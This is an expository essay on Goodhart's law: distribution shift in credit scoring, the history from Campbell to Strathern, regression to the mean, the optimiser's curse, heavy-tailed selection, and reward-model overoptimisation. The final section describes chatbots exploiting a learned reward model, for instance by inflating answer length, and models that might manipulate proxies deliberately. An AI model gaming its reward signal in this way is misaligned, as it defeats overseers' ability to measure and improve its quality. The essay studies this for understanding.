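# Optimisation pressure and the instability of predictions

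## Why patterns in past data fail when people act on them

Predictions learned from past data often lose accuracy once people start to use them. Central bankers found this in the 1970s with equations that linked the money supply to incomes and interest rates. Schools find it with test scores, and companies find it with machine-learning models that did well in trials but badly in use. In each case, a number stops tracking what it used to track, but the causes differ, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

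### Learning from a sample

A predictive model is a rule that estimates an unknown fact about a case from the known ones. Engineers build it by collecting past cases whose outcomes are known and adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its estimates match those outcomes as closely as possible.

A hypothetical lender wants to know which applicants will repay. Its records are like those used in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which cover 1,347,681 loans from June 2007 to December 2018, 19.98% of which ended in default. Each loan has ten facts about the borrower and the loan, including income, debt-to-income ratio, credit score, length of employment and home ownership. Statisticians call these facts features and write them as $x$. The outcome, default or repayment, is $y$.

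For a past loan $z=(x,y)$, a loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how far the estimate of a model with parameters $\theta$ fell from the truth. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ loans on record:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

The lender already knows how those loans ended, so it cares about the expected loss on loans it has yet to make, $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\ell(z;\theta)]$, where $D$ is the distribution that future cases come from. The average over old loans is a good guide to this loss if the model is not so flexible that it memorises the sample, and if old and new loans are independent draws from the same $D$. More old data helps prevent memorising, but it can't guarantee that new loans will come from the same distribution as the old ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative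 Prediction* that the standard theory of machine learning assumes they will, because it treats the data source as fixed whatever any model predicts.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as $p_{\text{train}}\neq p_{\text{test}}$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out a finer classification. It factors the joint distribution of features and outcomes in two ways, $P(X,Y)=P(Y|X)P(X)=P(X|Y)P(Y)$, and classifies shifts by which factor has changed.

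To see why the sorting matters, suppose half the lender's past borrowers had heavy debts and half had light debts. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second defaulted, the overall default rate was 20%.

- Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y|X)$ stays put. An advertising campaign raises the share of heavily indebted borrowers to 80%. Defaults rise to 26%, yet the model's estimate for each kind of borrower is still right.
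- Under label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X|Y)$ stays put. A recession doubles the default rate to 40%, while defaulters as a group, and repayers as a group, look the way they always did. By Bayes' rule the risk for a heavily indebted borrower is now about 53%. The model still puts it at 30%.
- Under concept drift, $P(Y|X)$ changes and $P(X)$ stays put. The borrowers look the same on paper, but those with light debts now default a quarter of the time, perhaps because many owe money in places the application form never asks about.

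Concept drift is perhaps the hardest of these to adapt to, since it changes $P(Y|X)$, which is what the model set out to estimate. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that meaningful prediction of the new outcomes is not feasible without some assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

The lender's own decisions also bias its sample from the start. It learns who repays only from people it lent to, because rejected applicants leave no repayment record. Its decisions therefore shape its next batch of data even if nobody outside the company reacts to them. Credit analysts call the attempt to fill in the missing records "reject inference", and *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats it as closely related to the shift problem.

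### Goal, proxy and optimisation pressure

A recession would make the lender's estimates less accurate whether or not the lender used a model to make decisions. Other failures happen because the lender uses the model this way, and describing them requires three more terms.

The goal is what someone wants, and the proxy is the measurable stand-in they optimise. The lender's goal is loans repaid with interest, and its proxy is the score its model computes on the day of the application. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue that any metric is only a proxy for what people care about, as when platforms count clicks to learn what users like or officials count arrests to learn about crime.

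A proxy can be poor before anyone optimises for it. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a later stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, though they make little sense as causes of stroke. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and been given the matching billing code, not who had suffered a stroke, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. A proxy that is good at first and gets worse with use is a harder problem.

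Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours options that score high on some measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, model this simply. Each possible state $s$ of a system has a true value $G(s)$, which the decision-maker cannot see, and a proxy value $M(s)$, which it can. The decision-maker picks a threshold $c$ and allows only states with $M(s)\geq c$, so a higher $c$ means more pressure. For example, a lender applies much more pressure when it scores 100,000 applicants and lends to the top hundred than when it approves the better half. Comparing more candidates or training a model for longer also adds pressure.

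Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Part of the difficulty is that the evidence for a proxy usually comes from a period when nobody was selecting hard on it. For example, lenders check that a credit score tracked repayment during such a period, then start relying heavily on the score to choose borrowers.

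### Morgenstern, Campbell, Goodhart, Strathern

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could not make economic forecasting work. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, his reason was that a forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted.

In the 1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Under pressure to raise it, officers could leave complaints unrecorded, and a burglar could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, some of which he may never have committed. Another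 was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

The problem is usually named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist, who recounts its origin in *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). He joined the Bank of England in 1968 and was asked to find out whether the demand for money was predictable. It seemed to be, because his 1970 results showed a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates, both for a narrow measure of money and for a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone could then control money growth, and it set out the new regime in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money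 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and his equation "broke down within a couple of years of being estimated".

Goodhart attributed much of the problem to the change of rules, whereas critics blamed lax monetary policy. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered such high interest rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The narrow measure remained stable through the same disturbance. Goodhart also found that money equations had performed badly in most developed countries, and that the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

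Goodhart turned this into what he calls a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the version that Manheim and Garrabrant quote, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. When Goodhart recalled the line in 1997, he left out "tend to". He linked its serious side to the Lucas critique, a related argument about economic policy models, and said it felt slightly odd to owe his public reputation to a minor footnote.

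This evidence is only suggestive. The British episode combined a new rule, a boom and loose policy, whose effects are hard to separate, and Goodhart gives no figures for his comparison across countries. Later retellings also simplify the story. In Goodhart's own account of those years, the Bank preferred broad money as an indicator and relied on his equation to justify a reform, whereas Thomas and Uminsky describe central banks adopting monetary measures as targets and then seeing the link with inflation break.

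The wording most people know came later still, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997) and reworking a line from a chapter by Keith Hoskin. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it is also stronger than the history supports. Goodhart described a tendency in a relationship between two quantities, whereas Strathern condemned the measure outright. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits Campbell with having the idea first and says Goodhart reached it independently afterwards.

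### Four ways a proxy breaks

None of these sayings supplies a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier essay by Garrabrant, separate four.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, $M=G+\varepsilon$, then selecting for high $M$ also selects for high $\varepsilon$. Some of the lender's top-scoring applicants scored too high by luck, so as a group they repay less reliably than their scores predict. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest form to counter, because Bayesian statistics can discount a high score for the error it probably contains. These claims are compatible, because the discount corrects the lender's expectations without making the lucky applicants more reliable.

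Extremal Goodhart happens when selection favours cases outside the range the data covered. The old relationship may have been a simplification that held only in the middle of the range, or the world may work differently at the extremes, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register. Suppose the lender's records show that people with smaller debts default less. It then seeks applicants with no debts and finds people who have never borrowed, about whom it has almost no records.

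Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone intervenes. Suppose a lender notices that borrowers with savings accounts repay more often, and opens one for every new customer. The accounts had been a sign of spare income. Opening more of them doesn't give customers any more income, and the lender can no longer use them to tell which new customers have it. This can happen even when the person intervening has understood everything correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner with a correct model of wind speeds who builds so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind.

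Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. Applicants learn that the lender looks at card balances and move their debts to a relative for the month they apply. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law in this category, along with the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

The paper notes that these effects often occur together, but they have different requirements. Noise and extrapolation can ruin a proxy even when the decision-maker only chooses among existing options. The causal variant requires the decision-maker to change something, and the adversarial variant requires somebody else to respond. Goodhart's own episode, as he describes it, looks like a mixture, because the Bank changed the rules and then banks and borrowers pursued their own profit under the new ones.

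### Predictions that change what they predict

Performativity is the causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. It overlaps with Goodhart's law, and writers often conflate the two. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, with the example of a navigation service. A crowd is leaving a concert, an accident has partly blocked the main road, and the service predicts that a small country road will be quickest. Enough drivers follow the advice to jam the country road, so the forecast fails even though nobody was gaming a measure.

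The absence of gaming doesn't quite distinguish the two, since the windmills involve no gaming either. One could even describe the drivers as optimising a proxy, the predicted travel time, and classify the traffic jam as causal Goodhart. The difference is clearer in cases where only one of the two occurs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. The prediction is performative because it influences its own target, but it comes true, so the predictive pattern hasn't broken down. Picking the luckiest scores from a fixed pool of applicants is a Goodhart effect without performativity, because the selection doesn't change any applicant's chance of repaying.

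Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the true risk is higher than predicted, even if no customer has tried to fool the model. They suggest that the bank might solve this by taking the interest rate into account in its predictions. They think customers who change their finances to suit the model are harder to deal with. Such customers are a textbook case of adversarial Goodhart.

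All of these appear in the lender's books as a gap between expected and actual defaults. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that performativity often shows up as ordinary distribution shift, as a recession would. The right remedy still depends on the cause. Discounting the highest scores for luck is a sound way to correct for noise, but it does nothing about an applicant who keeps debts in a cousin's name until the loan comes through.

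## Selecting the highest scores

Discounting a high score for luck takes an estimate of how much luck it contains. That depends on how noisy the measure is and, even more, on how often very large errors occur. The model behind regressional Goodhart, in which the measure is the goal plus random error, is enough to work it out:

$$M=G+\xi$$

The error $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) is independent of the goal, and selecting an applicant changes neither.

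### How much of a high score is real

Suppose $G$ and $\xi$ both follow bell curves (normal distributions) centred on zero, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$, and an applicant scores $m$. If the applicant's true quality is $g$, the error must have been $m-g$. The probability of that combination is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{g^2}{2\sigma_G^2}-\frac{(m-g)^2}{2\sigma_\xi^2}\right)$$

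As a function of $g$ this is another bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where $g/\sigma_G^2=(m-g)/\sigma_\xi^2$. Solving for $g$ gives the expected goal at a given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2}\,m=\rho^2 m$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between measure and goal. A very high score could come from a superb applicant or a very lucky one, and the likeliest explanation is some of each. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: people who stand out on an imperfect measure stand out less, on average, on the thing it measures.

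When both variances are 1, $\rho^2=\tfrac12$. The best of 10 candidates then scores 2.18 on average, the best of 100 scores 3.55 and the best of 1,000 scores 4.58. Those winners average 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29 on the goal. Taking the top scorer out of $n$ candidates is called best-of-$n$ selection. In this example, a larger $n$ finds better candidates but also widens the gap between their scores and their values on the goal.

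Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) make the same calculation for AI benchmarks in *Photons = Tokens*. A share $\rho^2$ of the selected gain is genuine regardless of the number of candidates, and only a better measure can raise that share. They call the remainder "pure gaming", which is an odd name because in this model it is only luck.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, brought this problem to the attention of people who rank investments and projects by estimated value. Even when the estimates are unbiased, so that each is right on average for its own option, the option with the highest estimate will tend to turn out to be worth less than estimated.

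In a simple example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. With thirty such options, the expected shortfall is about 2.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader noticed a fault in the simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original article, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

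Auctions have their own version, the winner's curse, because the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) relays figures from a review. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In such experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money, as one would expect if the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value when there are more bidders. The oil figures are weaker evidence than they look because they show how far apart the bidders were without showing what the oil was worth.

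As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst first states how the true values of such options usually vary, then combines that with each estimate. For normal variables, this adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, multiplies each estimate's distance from the mean by $\rho^2$, as in the formula above.

Shrinking estimates towards the mean works reasonably well in practice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) used 167 experiments that Meta later repeated on fresh samples to compare three ways of predicting the repeat result from the first. Shrinking every estimate by the same rule cut the average error by 12% relative to the raw estimates. Shrinking extreme estimates less cut it by 21%, because the uniform rule had pulled some real successes too far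 towards the mean.

An analyst can use shrinkage without knowing how strict the selection was, provided that the options are a fair sample of the kind the analyst had in mind. Mudd and colleagues explain that shrinkage is enough if a company tests many different product changes and launches the winners. But if the company tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the tests that passed, the analysis must also account for the missing tests.

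Correcting a forecast does not necessarily improve the choice based on it. Suppose web page A actually earns 10 cents per visitor and page B earns 9, but a test estimates 10.5 for A and 11 for B. The company picks B, overestimates its earnings by 2 cents per visitor and forgoes the extra 1 cent that A would have earned. If both estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them lowers the forecast for B but still leaves B ranked first.

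*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) simulated a range of such tests and found no correction that was best for every purpose. The raw averages did well for choosing an option. Picking the winner on one part of the data and estimating its value on another often helped with forecasting, at least when the options were similar. But corrections can make an estimate less precise, and a company may then be unable to tell whether a new page beats its old one.

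Shrinkage does change the choice when some candidates' scores are noisier than others'. Suppose again that true quality has variance 1. An applicant with a short credit history scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and another with a long history scores 2 with an error variance of 1. Their expected qualities are 0.6 and 1.0, so the applicant with the lower score is the better choice. *Decision System Engineering* points out that a lender that applies one cut-off to raw scores will admit too many people from the noisier group, and that those it admits from that group will be worse on average.

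### Light and heavy tails

This arithmetic assumes a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. They are less rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. The standard example is a power law, whose density is proportional to $x^{-\beta}$ above some minimum.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) includes a formula for the median of the largest of $K$ power-law draws. With $\beta=3.5$ and a minimum of 1, the median is 2.9 for 10 draws, 7.3 for 100 and 18 for 1,000. For a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the average largest draw is 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2. As the pool of candidates grows, the largest power-law errors soon far exceed the value of any goal that has an upper limit.

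In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how strongly measure and goal correlate among only the top fraction $\alpha$ of scorers, and what happens to that correlation as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

When goal and error are both normal, this correlation falls slowly towards zero as selection becomes stricter. In the example with both variances equal to 1, it is 0.71 among all candidates, 0.52 in the top half, 0.30 in the top 1% and 0.19 in the top one in a million. The average goal still rises, from 0.56 in the top half to 1.88 in the top 1% and 3.50 in the top one in a million. The correlation drops because top scorers have nearly identical scores, and the small differences between them reveal little about the goal, although scoring above the threshold is still evidence of a high goal.

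Heavier tails make a bar less effective at separating good options from bad ones. For a goal that lies between 0 and 1, the table shows how many times more likely the best possible option is than the worst to clear a given bar.

| Error distribution | Bar at 4 | Bar at 10 | Bar at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 43 | about 15,000 | over $10^{43}$ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
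| Power law, $\beta=3.5$, minimum 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

With normal error, raising the cutoff separates good options from bad ones more and more sharply, and the expected goal value approaches its maximum. With exponential error, raising the cutoff beyond a certain point doesn't change how much likelier good options are to pass than bad ones, so the expected goal value levels off. With power-law error, a high enough cutoff hardly distinguishes good options from bad ones, so the expected goal value rises at first, then falls back towards the average of the whole pool.

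On the way down, the correlation among top scorers turns negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang trace this to a property of power laws: the larger an error is already known to be, the further beyond that point it is likely to go. Among options that clear a high bar $m$, those with true value $g$ have an average score of

$$\mathbb{E}[M\mid M\geq m,\ G=g]=m+\frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

which decreases as $g$ increases. With $\beta=3.5$ and a bar of 4, the worst options that get through average 6.7 and the best average 6.0. A bad option needs a bigger error to clear the bar, and errors that big tend to overshoot.

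*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version of these results for options that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold brings the expected goal value of the selected options back towards the mean for all options. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal value has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

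If the error is independent of the goal, selecting by score may gain nothing, but on average it can't do worse than picking at random. This is because a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear any threshold or to be chosen in any best-of-$n$ selection.

### Two rules of thumb

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give two rough limits on how selective to be. Both use the noise-to-signal ratio $\varepsilon$, which is the error's standard deviation divided by the goal's. The overall correlation $\rho$ gives this ratio as $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$.

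With heavy-tailed error, selecting a fraction smaller than $\alpha=\varepsilon$ may be counterproductive. With normal error, the measure remains useful down to roughly $\alpha=e^{-1/(2\varepsilon^2)}$. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14% with heavy-tailed error, compared with about 2 candidates in 100 billion with normal error. At a correlation of 0.9, the limits are 48% and 12%, respectively.

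A correlation is therefore very little guide to how hard one can safely select, unless one also knows something about the tails. The normal and heavy-tailed limits also mark different events. Past the normal limit, scores no longer rank the top candidates well, but the goal still rises with further selection, so there is no reason to stop. The heavy-tailed limit is closer to a point where further selection does harm.

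It also assumes that the goal has an upper limit. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail too, thinner than the error's, the harm appeared only under much stronger selection. In their example $\varepsilon$ was 1/256, but the harm began only at around the top one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure improves under selection, and its correlation with the goal among top scorers approaches 1.

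This explains why the more flexible rule did well at Meta. It barely adjusts the most extreme estimates, which makes sense if errors are roughly normal and a few product changes really are outstanding. The rule would be wrong for heavy-tailed errors, because the most extreme scores are then the least trustworthy.

Some distributions don't fit clearly into either category. For a log-normal error (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve), El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations suggest that the goal rises, falls, then rises again to a higher level than before, though they caution that this result may not be numerically reliable. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Whether or Where?* that with independent log-normal error and a bounded goal, the goal must eventually return to the pool's average, so the second rise, if real, must be temporary.

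### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a convenient assumption and often a false one. A credit score may be accurate for people with steady wages and wildly off for people close to bankruptcy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and classify the outcomes by what happens to the goal as the bar rises:

- In the benign case, the correlation among top scorers goes to zero but the goal still goes to its maximum.
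- In the weak case, the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In the strong case, the expected goal falls to its minimum.

Under the newer definitions, "no Goodhart" means that a measure stays positively correlated with the goal while the goal rises to its maximum. The 2024 paper used "strong" differently, to mean a negative correlation among top scorers. A bounded goal with independent power-law error was strong by that definition but is weak by the newer one, because the goal falls only to its average.

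For normal variables, dependence changes the numbers but not the type of outcome. Let the goal have variance $a$, the error a smaller variance $b$, and let their covariance be $c$. For a high bar $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With $a=4$ and $b=1$, the multiplier is 0.8 if quality and error are independent. It falls to 0.71 if $c=1$, because error then tends to rise with quality and accounts for more of the score. It rises to 1 if $c=-1$, because error then tends to lower the scores of good options, so one that scores highly anyway must be good. In all three cases, expected quality still rises with the score.

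Without the requirement that the goal vary more than the error, $a+c$ can be negative, and higher scores then go with lower values of the goal. But $a+c$ is also the covariance between goal and measure in the whole pool, so ordinary data would reveal this problem before anyone selected on the measure.

There is no such warning when the error is heavy-tailed. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and minimum 0, and the worst options have the largest errors. The expected goal above a high bar $m$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $b$ now denotes the exponent of the error's power law. With $b=3$ and a minimum error of 1, options scoring above 20 have an average goal of about 0.0025. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the expected goal shrink faster in this set-up, because only an even worse option could then have produced so large an error.

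El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built a more extreme case, in which the expected goal falls without limit. In their case, the error has the same mean (zero) and variance at every level of the goal, so checking either would not reveal the problem. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and it is thickest for the worst options.

Normally distributed errors can do similar damage if their variance differs between options. Gui and colleagues show that when a bad option has the largest error variance, extreme scores come mostly from options like it, and best-of-$n$ can be worse than a random pick. In one simulated case where selection eventually backfired, the measure still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

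Gui and colleagues have data on how often this happens outside simulations. They took public sets of 32 AI-written answers per question, already marked correct or incorrect, and had 13 scoring models pick the best answer in five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring answers were worse than average, and all six were in the same code-writing task. In the worst case, with a scorer called InternLM2-7B, the top-scoring program out of 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than a randomly chosen one. Errors that are independent of whether a program works can't produce that result, whatever their distribution, so this scorer's errors must have depended on whether the program worked.

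The other 59 combinations are mildly reassuring, but only for pools of 32. Gui and colleagues write the expected goal of the best of $n$ as

$$V_n=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average goal of options at score quantile $u$ (0 for the lowest score, 1 for the highest). As $n$ grows, the weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ piles up at the top. At $n=64$ nearly half of it already falls on the top 1% of scores. A defect confined to the top 0.1% hardly matters until someone chooses among about a thousand candidates, and no test on a smaller pool can rule it out.

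In simulations, an error distribution with only slightly heavy tails looked safe up to 512 candidates, though the theory guarantees that it eventually fails. This guarantee matters little in practice to someone who will never compare more than 512 candidates.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, the candidates exist before anyone selects among them, and their scores and true values stay fixed. This is close to the situation of a lender reviewing last month's applications. The model doesn't fit a lender that publishes its scoring rule, because future applicants can rearrange their finances to suit the rule. It fits auctions only partly, because experienced bidders know about the winner's curse and may lower their bids to allow for it.

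The goal and the error may also depend on the decision. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this for recommendation systems, which can change the users whose satisfaction they are supposed to predict. A test on old data then misjudges a system even without noise.

The model also doesn't cover how candidates are produced. It assumes a stable pool, so the errors observed in a sample are a guide to the errors in the rest. When a company trains an AI system to score highly, for instance on a learned score called a reward model, each round of training changes the system's answers. Those answers can become very different from the ones on which anyone checked the score, and the size of the score's errors on them is unknown.

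## Training a model against a learned score

When a company trains a chatbot for higher scores, noise still matters, but extremal Goodhart is the greater danger because training can push the chatbot's answers outside the range of the data used to learn the score.

### One round of training

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and outputs a number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. To train one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which they prefer. The usual assumption, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, set out, is that the chance of someone preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

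$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance and a gap of 3 to 95%. Training adjusts the network until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The reward model can then score any number of answers without further human help, and the developers use it to train the chatbot. In each round the chatbot writes answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted chatbot. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

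Suppose that in the recorded pairs the longer answer was nearly always the better one. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and each round of training makes the chatbot's answers a little longer, until they are longer than any in the recorded pairs. The score still goes up, because nothing in the data showed that three pages are a bad reply to a yes-or-no question. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general pattern in which strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

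KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the chatbot has moved. If the original gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the trained version gives it with probability $\pi(y)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence between the trained model's distribution of answers and the original model's is zero when the two are identical. If a chatbot used to give short and long answers equally often and now gives long ones 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2\approx 0.37$, in units called nats. Choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, known as best-of-$n$, also shifts the distribution. The divergence is then $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000.

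### The founding experiment

Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept back a tenth for checking, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

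With either method the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. They called this overoptimisation. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves fitted the gold score, measured from its starting value:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the gains shrink with distance. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The second curve has infinite slope at $d=0$, so it is only a fit over the measured range.

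Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so the peaks lie at

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\qquad\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

and their heights are $\alpha^2/4\beta$ and $\beta\,d^*_{\text{RL}}$. The best-of-$n$ gain is gone at twice the distance of its peak. The reinforcement-learning gain lasts until $e\approx2.7$ times the distance.

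For best-of-$n$ with the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. With 60,000 candidates the score is still 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, by contrast, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the fitted curve holds that far, a run 2.7 times as long as the one that maximises the gold score loses the whole gain, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

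Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it held. They had therefore predicted in advance how the measure would fail, although the extrapolation was smaller than the sixtyfold increase in candidates suggests, since $d$ only rose from 2.4 to 3.2. As proxies got larger, $\beta$ shrank smoothly, so results from some proxy sizes could be used to predict the peak for others. More comparisons also helped, but only once there were about 2,000; with fewer, the proxies hardly beat chance.

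A developer can therefore forecast overoptimisation if the set-up stays the same, but the forecast doesn't carry over even to another optimisation method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach similar gold scores, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. A model can drift a long way in directions that affect neither the learned score nor the gold score, or change its behaviour substantially with a small, well-aimed shift.

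The second curve also suggests why developers keep collecting new human judgements during training. If they cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each, the formula applies to $k$ short trips in place of one long one:

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, optimising in one stage to the peak at $d=2.72$ raises the gold score by 1.36. Four stages over the same distance would raise it by 3.24, but this is a calculation that Gao and colleagues did not test, and it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every stage. It must also fail for very short stages, since otherwise dividing the distance into more stages could increase the gain without limit.

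They explain the two coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Ordinary noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy, which shows up in $\alpha$. But independent, normally distributed noise would never make the gold score fall, so the fall must have another cause. They attribute most of the fall, and most of $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart. This reading of the curves is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the causes.

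The gold model is a stand-in for human judgement, and it probably resembles the proxies more than a person would, since all of them are GPT-3 models. The experiment also could not capture any gap between what human labellers choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves "may break down" once models can manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do.

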